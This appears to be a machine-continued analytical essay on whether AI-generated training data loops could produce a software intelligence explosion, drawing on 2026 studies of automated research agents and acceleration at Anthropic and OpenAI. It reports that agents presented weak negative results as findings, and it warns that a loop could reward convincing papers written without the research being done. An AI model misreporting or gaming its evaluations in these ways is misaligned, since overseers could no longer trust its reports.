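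The average idea improved on both problems, with accuracy rising from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 batches on the post-training problem and the score rising from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 batches on the pretraining problem. Both averages were still below the unmodified starting code's scores of 48.0% and about 0.307. More importantly, the best idea in each batch showed no clear upward trend on either problem.

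The model had mostly learned to propose safe ideas. At the start of the pretraining run, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: swapping one standard type of normalisation layer for another, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning also became shorter, whereas R1-Zero's had grown longer. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training discouraged them.

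The scoring probably contributed to this. On the pretraining problem, the best idea from the earlier search would have scored 0.318, only 3.6% more than the unchanged code, while a crash scored zero. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to match the average score of a harmless change that always runs. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because on the post-training problem the best idea from the search scored 45% more than the starting code, and training still didn't raise the maximum.

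Si and colleagues compare this with the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found. Such a loss matters more in research than in an exam, because a developer who tests 128 ideas can throw away 127, so one excellent idea is worth more than a high average. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None of these brought a clear gain in the first few batches, and they stopped the trials early. The collapse may therefore have a fairly simple remedy that nobody had found at the time, just as a different training formula preserved variety in Self-Guided Self-Play.

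Testing ideas by experiment also takes a lot of compute. The pretraining run tested about 8,700 ideas, which would have taken 29,000 GPU-hours if each had used its full 25 minutes on eight GPUs, even though the model was tiny. By contrast, R1-Zero learned from millions of answers, and a program could check most of them almost instantly.

The study does not show whether the ideator became a better researcher in general. Each run trained it on a single research problem, and the researchers did not test the trained model on others. They also did not check whether the best ideas would work on larger models or different data. The small study of Multi-Agent Self-Supervision found some transfer to new research tasks, though other AI models judged the results.

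### How well AI did research in late 2026

The models in these experiments are well behind those that leading developers now use for their own research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its human research staff.

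Writing code was the largest category of the agents' work at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring grew quickly. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Each researcher was running more experiments, but researchers also had more computing power, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

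A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how unevenly the agents performed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
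| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents, not just greater ability. When surveyed about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

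Success rates of 35% to 46% would suit a training loop well if the agents solve the same tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. A reliable judge is harder to get. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded uncertain cases. Training only on the remaining tasks would give the agents no practice at work whose success is hard to determine, including much of the planning that people still do.

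The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models averaged 65% in October. In a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

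On Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a closed loop, a model that graded research this way would fill its successor's training data with its own habits and discard the examples most worth learning from. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks are only a partial guide to how well the same models would design a training method.

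### Faster progress at Anthropic

A developer can also measure the effect of AI on research by how quickly its models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

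The estimate is uncertain. It relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

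METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and at twice the old rate with it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

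Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI's contribution to research as a plausible cause. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had.

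AI that only assists people could account for an acceleration of this size. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon. The published report does not break the acceleration down by training stage, so readers can't tell how much came from AI that writes code and runs experiments for people, and how much from models that produce or grade their successors' training data.

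## Does the evidence carry over to general AI research ability?

Getting from loops that worked in games, mathematics and code to a loop that trains AI researchers takes four premises:

1. Self-generated data loops have produced better training data than people could have supplied.
2. AI research has judges good enough to run such a loop.
3. The gains reach research ability as a whole, not just the tasks the loop practises.
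4. The loop does not plateau too early, before its models can speed up the next round.

If all four hold, each model could supply much of its successor's training data, and a shortage of human data would not stop a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought reaches a similar conclusion, relying partly on precedent and partly on other arguments, and he concedes several weak points.

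### Better data than people can supply

The evidence supports this premise where results can be checked reliably. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that no human could have played, and Davidson argues that reinforcement learning already gives language models data above human quality. Experts can set tasks they could not solve, as long as they can check the answers, and a model's correct solutions then serve as demonstrations.

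Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, was less impressed by the record for language models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that they had no equivalent of self-play yet. He asked why one model couldn't write increasingly hard problems for another to solve, and expected someone to make this work. Absolute Zero and R-Zero do what he describes, so his objection no longer holds as he put it. But he wanted a convincing demonstration, and R-Zero's gains faded after a few rounds, while results in theorem proving have been more durable.

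Karpathy also said that language models lack a culture, meaning a growing body of knowledge that they write for one another. The filtered solutions that DeepSeek passed from one model to the next are a rudimentary version of this. They taught a way of reasoning about known problems but did not pass on new discoveries.

### Longer thinking in place of search

Much of research is work for which nobody has set a checkable task. Davidson expects AI to produce better demonstrations of such work by thinking for a long time about each one. The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who compared it with AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).

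Christiano starts with a weak policy that answers questions quickly. A slower process, which he calls amplification, uses the policy many times to reach a better answer, for instance by breaking a question into parts and answering each separately. The policy then trains to imitate the better answer, as in expert iteration. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy is the network and amplification is the tree search. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, developed the approach to train AI on problems too complicated for people to judge. Their aim was to make AI safer, not to forecast how fast it would improve.

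The comparison assumes that longer thinking improves answers as reliably as search improves moves. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time on the first try, but could instead split it into ten parts, all of which must be right. If it gets each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the combined answer is right 60% of the time, and training the model to imitate it would help. At 90% per part, the combined answer is right only 35% of the time, and imitating it would make the model worse.

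It also assumes that errors do not build up from round to round. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the search always has a real result to learn from. Thinking longer about a research question does not guarantee such a result. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He describes the process as converging on a policy that further amplification would not change, but such a policy could still be wrong, as it was when models graded their own logic puzzles.

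A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about AlphaGo's lessons for language models, suggests asking where the improvement comes from in any self-improvement loop. A Go simulator contains everything that matters to the game, whereas a language model that only thinks for longer learns nothing new about the world. The commenter proposes that the model work out which unknown fact would settle the most questions, then get the answer from a person or an experiment.

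AI research is well placed to use this remedy because its experiments already run on computers, while a model working on chemistry has to wait for a laboratory. The same commenter's claim that self-training always stops working after two or three rounds has held up less well, since Self-Guided Self-Play kept solving new problems for 200 rounds.

### Judges for open-ended research

Researchers can test some ideas by experiment, as Si and colleagues did, but experiments can't easily show whether a question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports a paper's conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle research that requires these judgments. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8.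 The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

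The study covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. Its most useful finding for a training loop is that the AI reviewers the agents consulted never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. These AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

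AI reviewers could therefore recognise faults that the agents did not fix, and a training loop can exploit that kind of gap. But giving every paper the same verdict provides no training signal, so the reviewers would need to tell bad papers from slightly better ones. The test also does not show whether they can recognise excellent research, because the agents produced none. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, warns that a paper can read well even though its authors never ran the experiments as described. A loop that rewarded convincing papers might teach models to write them without doing the research.

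Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, makes a broader version of this objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks real-world use is needed to reveal where an AI is failing.

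Davidson replies that AI research is itself a real-world use, and that AI companies have complete access to it. They can see whether a new training method produces a better model and study what went wrong if it doesn't. This is a good answer for methods that developers can test quickly. It is weaker for skills beyond AI research, which are Reed's main concern, and for research decisions that take months to evaluate.

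### How AI research differs from Go

The table compares self-play in Go with an automated experiment and an open-ended project. In the first two columns, chip time per trial is the total chip time divided by the number of trials.

| | Go (AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero) | Small experiment (Si and colleagues) | Open-ended project (Kirgis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | About 40 chip-seconds | Up to 12,000 GPU-seconds | Up to $3,000, plus experiments and expert review |
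| Delay before the result | A minute or two | 25 minutes | Six days, plus the review |
| Noise in the result | None | Repeated runs differ somewhat | Reviewers often disagree |
| Who chooses the question | The rules of the game | The researchers | The authors of the original papers |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. The same number of research projects, at $3,000 each, would cost about $16 billion. Testing 8,700 ideas, as Si and colleagues did on their pretraining problem, would cost $26 million at that price. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer. They could therefore afford thousands of trials, but not millions unless projects become much cheaper. But in the experiment by Si and colleagues, 8,700 trials taught the model mainly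 to propose safe ideas.

Six days is also an optimistic estimate of the delay, because a paper's acceptance doesn't show that its idea will work in a much larger model. A company can run many projects at once, but each round of training still has to wait for the results of the last.

Peer review decisions are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee independently reverses the correct verdict with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is a quarter when ε is about 15%. If these errors are random, the average training update is 1 − 2ε, or about 70%, of the size it would be with correct verdicts. A training loop could make up for this by grading roughly twice as many papers, but that would not correct a bias that all reviewers share,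 such as a preference for fashionable topics.

**Choice of question.** *Into the Unknown* has a scientist supply the research direction, because when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may result from a poor idea, poor execution or both. In a training loop, a bad result would therefore discourage both the choice of question and the way the agent pursued it, even if only one was at fault.

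### Self-driving cars

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the NeurIPS test, describe the development of self-driving cars as a loop much like AlphaZero's. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This loop took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

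A failed training experiment wastes computing time, but it doesn't injure anyone, as a self-driving car's mistake can. Narayanan and Kapoor largely allow for this difference. Their argument is about applying AI in the wider world, and they accept that AI might speed up research on AI methods without limit. Self-driving is therefore a better guide to how much slow feedback would hold back a loop inside an AI company than to how much physical danger would.

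They also give a reason to doubt that more research means faster progress. AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas, and a study of over a billion citations found that new ideas catch on less easily in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers could avoid this problem if they explored more widely than people do. There is little sign of that so far, and the model that Si and colleagues trained explored less and less.

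Karpathy draws a different lesson from his years at Tesla, which he calls the "march of nines": going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that car developers had to spend years on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy doubted that models already have as much of this as Patel suggested. Research can also tolerate more failed attempts than driving can, as long as somebody can identify the successful ones. Reliability matters more within a long project, where one unnoticed mistake can invalidate everything that follows.

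### From practised skills to research as a whole

Davidson's case for broad gains depends on distinguishing trained networks from learning algorithms. A network trained to master chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train networks to play either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. People learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting. He concludes that a good learning algorithm discovered inside a data centre would probably work in the outside world too.

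The algorithm he has in mind could learn a skill from as few examples as a person needs. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Companies could develop candidate algorithms on coding and mathematics, then test them on very different digital tasks, such as using accounting software or playing a video game, to see which transfer.

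The record supports the distinction, and the learning rules DiscoRL discovered also transferred to new games. But a transferable algorithm still needs tasks and a way to judge results, as AlphaZero did for each new game. The argument also assumes that an AI already superhuman at AI research finds the better algorithm, so it can't explain how AI reaches that level.

Davidson accepts that data shortages could significantly delay that earlier stage. Coding data is abundant, but much less data demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. He also thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise rather poorly. If this continues, developers may have to build separate training tasks for most parts of the research process.

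The gains may not need to cover every part of AI research before it speeds up. Davidson puts the start of an explosion at the point where a company would progress as fast with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The company would still have those researchers, who could concentrate on the parts AI does worst. As a rough guess, AIs and people together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast. But this early speed-up would come partly from AI assisting people, and self-play is not a direct precedent for that.

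Reed sees the missing data as a more serious obstacle. He told Transformer that AI research combines many skills that people learn through experience, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. He suspects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail. Delays like these could add up to several years. He also expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

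Davidson answers that AI companies have strong incentives to collect whatever data they need, and that better learning algorithms will need less of it. The companies also have a source that Reed's example leaves out, which is the digital record of their AI agents' work. Agents at OpenAI already do a large amount of research work, and every step they take is recorded. These records could provide plenty of training data for coding and running experiments. They contain much less high-level planning, because people still do most of it, so the objection is strongest for planning, the skill that Davidson identifies as short of data.

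Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can make these environments, and that trying to go too quickly would "just produce slop". His company needs experts at attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach models to resist such attacks, and the supply of those experts is limited.

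Davidson thinks AI can increasingly do this work itself, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. Results so far favour McIntyre's view. R-Zero's conjecturer mostly repeated old problems, and Self-Guided Self-Play relied on researchers to correct its guide. But SWE-growth built useful repair tasks from real software, so models can already make some environments when tests exist to check them. McIntyre sells expert-built environments, so he knows the problem first-hand but also has a financial interest in it being hard. He accepts that the situation could eventually change.

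### Does each step get harder?

Even if a loop can train better researchers, it will produce an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Davidson expects the loss of human data to slow progress in two ways.

One is that improving data gets harder above the human-quality ceiling, where AI can no longer copy what experts know. He calls the other the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such body of writing will exist, and models that need huge numbers of examples will not learn it well from a few AI-written papers. A company could have its AI write a large and varied set of texts and exercises on the new technique, but that takes time and computing power.

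Davidson argues that neither problem prevents acceleration, because each slows every step by a similar factor. Suppose three successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with plenty of human data, so that each takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If the lack of data makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each still takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

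The result changes if the handicap grows:

| How much longer each step takes | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.5 times every time | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1.5, 1.8, then 2.16 times | 18 months | 14.4 months | 11.5 months |
| 1.5, 2.25, then 3.375 times | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1.5, 3, then 6 times | 18 months | 24 months | 32 months |

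Without the handicap, each step would take s times as long as the previous one. If the handicap is multiplied by g at each step, progress accelerates only if s × g is less than 1. Here s is two-thirds, so g must be less than 1.5.

Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step can draw on human data once AI is above the human ceiling, so later steps lose no more than earlier ones. That holds for the missing human data, but later steps also depend on whatever replaces it, and the replacement could get worse. R-Zero's answer keys got worse, and Song and colleagues found that a given verifier helps less with a stronger model. Research problems may also need longer and larger experiments as the easy improvements run out.

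Some evidence points the other way. In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, the model improved at judging as well as at research. The paradigm tax should disappear once AI can master new ideas without a large body of human writing. Data in many areas has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, and Davidson argues that if software progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small. He would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

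One reader of Forethought's analysis doubts that an explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so a researcher must keep updating it from a few recent results. If AI can't do that, its judgement would become more outdated with each new technique, just when Davidson expects progress to accelerate sharply.

Davidson considers computing power a more serious obstacle to acceleration than data. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models on more data. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast without this scaling, he thinks that could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. Results from games give some support to this worry, since Connect Four networks had to grow to keep improving. KataGo gained a lot from better methods, but a software intelligence explosion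 would require such gains to continue with little new hardware.
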